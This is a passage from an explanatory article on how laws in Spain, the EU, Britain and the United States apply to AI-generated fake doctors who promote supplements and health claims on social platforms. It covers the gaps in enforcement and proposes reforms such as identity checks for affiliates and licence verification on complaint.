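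Spain has a similar ban in Royal Decree 1907/1996. Emilio José Molina, who campaigns against pseudoscientific therapies, told Maldita.es that it prohibits ads that use testimonials from health professionals, celebrities or "real or supposed patients" to promote consumption. The word "supposed" covers invented patients.

Article 403 of Spain's Criminal Code punishes people who practise medicine without the required qualification, and punishes them more severely if they publicly claim to be doctors. The Spanish Supreme Court has treated white coats and staged consulting rooms as part of the deception. Maldita.es argues that this applies online too. It probably should, but the operator of an avatar hasn't worn a white coat or examined anyone. A prosecutor would have to find the operator and then persuade a court that this person practised medicine through the avatar.

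Many of the websites behind the Facebook accounts also lack the legal notice that Spain requires, according to Maldita.es. Inspectors can prove this violation quickly.

TikTok and Meta have more duties in the EU than in the United States. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can become liable if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. A precise complaint about the kidney video can give the platform that knowledge. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to public health, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission has to show that a company's overall measures are inadequate, so a fake doctor who stays online is not automatically a violation.

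In late 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million. Maldita.es notes that the reasons included selling blue checks without meaningfully verifying who was behind the accounts. Meta's system differs because it normally requires identity documents, but Meta would have trouble explaining how an invented doctor passed its checks.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on August 2, 2026, according to Croke Fairchild. It requires people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose them, and companies that provide AI tools to make their output detectable as AI-generated. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appears authentic. This clearly covers a video that imitates a real professor. An invented doctor resembles nobody in particular, so a regulator might have to rely on the video's resemblance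 to something else that exists, such as the hospital behind him.

### Britain's separate rules for ads and platforms

The UK's advertising code bans claims that a food supplement treats disease. It also bans health claims that cite an individual health professional. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies the code to affiliates as well as brands. It can order an ad withdrawn and publicly name the offender, but it can't issue fines. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of global turnover for breaking consumer law, which bans false claims that a product cures illness. Because it covers the whole country, it is unlikely to fine a single affiliate, though it might fine a large brand.

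The Online Safety Act, which governs platforms, doesn't require TikTok to remove health misinformation that is legal for adults to see. It does make it an offence to knowingly send false information, but only if the sender intends to cause serious enough psychological or physical harm. The offence may therefore not cover someone who sells kidney capsules to make money and doesn't care whether the buyer gets worse.

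The Act treats fraud as illegal content that platforms must tackle. The kidney video could qualify if the uploader knew the claim was false and made it for gain, but a moderator can't see what the uploader knew. "Yang Mun's" remarks about suffering would be much harder to call fraud.

### Where the law runs out

Most of these laws regulate advertising or trade, so their clearest gap is fake doctors who sell nothing. Many of the TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found had no product. A US law against all invented doctors could also fail in court. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals, partly because it applied even when the liar gained nothing. States can punish people who practise medicine without a licence, but general advice from a fictional surgeon is closer to speech than to medical treatment.

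Laws on medical titles also don't cover healers such as "Melanskia", who never claims to be a doctor. Advertising law still applies to her drink mix, so the gap matters most for vague advice and free videos.

Many laws forbid the kidney video, but to enforce them, somebody has to find the uploader and decide that the case is worth pursuing.

US law requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the identity of high-volume sellers, which should help investigators find the brand on TikTok Shop. The law doesn't cover affiliates, who promote goods but don't sell them. TikTok needs payment details to send affiliates their commission, so an agency could demand those records, but a false name or a foreign bank account may stop investigators from tracing the affiliate. The FTC can cooperate with foreign regulators, but a New York court's order to pay isn't automatically enforced in a country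 such as Pakistan.

Small individual losses also discourage lawsuits. If 13,800 people each lose $49, the total is about $676,000, but no individual has a reason to hire a lawyer. A class action can combine the claims, and US courts let such cases go ahead against food and supplement brands. But a class action makes little sense against an anonymous person who sells a €9.99 e-book.

Enforcement is also slow. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued the makers of Prevagen, a memory supplement, in January 2017, and a court barred their main memory claims in December 2024. That took almost eight years, even though the company had a known address and sold its product in ordinary pharmacies. Someone with an avatar app could have replaced the kidney doctor hundreds of times in that period.

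### Do governments need new laws?

Opponents of new disclosure laws can point out that the worst videos are already illegal. Reason Foundation, which considers California's bill a useful step, notes in *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026) that state law already banned misleading advertising. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that the advertising industry opposed the bill, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". Huamani's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) reports that a trade group said New York's bill would create uncertainty for brands.

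Honest companies would bear most of that burden, since a clothing shop with an AI-generated model will add the label and somebody who lies about kidney disease probably won't. Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted by Net Influencer, doubts that viewers are meaningfully deceived merely because a person in an ad isn't real. That seems right for the clothing model, but it's wrong for a doctor, because viewers listen to doctors for their supposed training.

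The best argument for disclosure laws is that violations are easy to prove. A state needs the video and proof that a computer generated the doctor, whereas showing that the kidney claim is false may require medical experts and a long dispute about evidence. Prosecutors have used tax charges in a similar way against criminals whose main crimes were hard to prove. But a $1,000 penalty won't deter someone who expects to earn $67,000, and viewers won't learn from an AI label that the speaker has no medical licence.

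On the day New York's governor signed the disclosure law, the White House also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Croke Fairchild says it is disputed whether the order covers laws like New York's, and that the law could also face a free-speech challenge. As of late August 2026, the firm knew of no major lawsuit against the law.

New rules could do more if they dealt with money and identity. Congress could restore the FTC's power to recover consumers' losses in federal court. That would help against every kind of health fraud, and the law wouldn't have to define AI. Congress could also extend the identity checks for marketplace sellers to affiliates who earn above a certain amount. Small creators would dislike the paperwork, but TikTok already needs their details to pay them.

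The law could require platforms to act on complaints about paid ads and shopping videos. The United States already has a similar rule for intimate images, including deepfakes, which platforms must remove within 48 hours of a valid request. Brazil's Supreme Court went further in June 2025, ruling that platforms are presumed liable for illegal paid ads unless they show they acted diligently and promptly.

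A health claim is harder to judge than an intimate image, and a rival could file false complaints to get a genuine doctor's video removed. A narrower duty would avoid much of both problems. When someone complains about a doctor selling a product, the platform could ask the uploader for the doctor's name and licence number, which a real doctor could supply in five minutes, and suspend the shopping link until it gets them.
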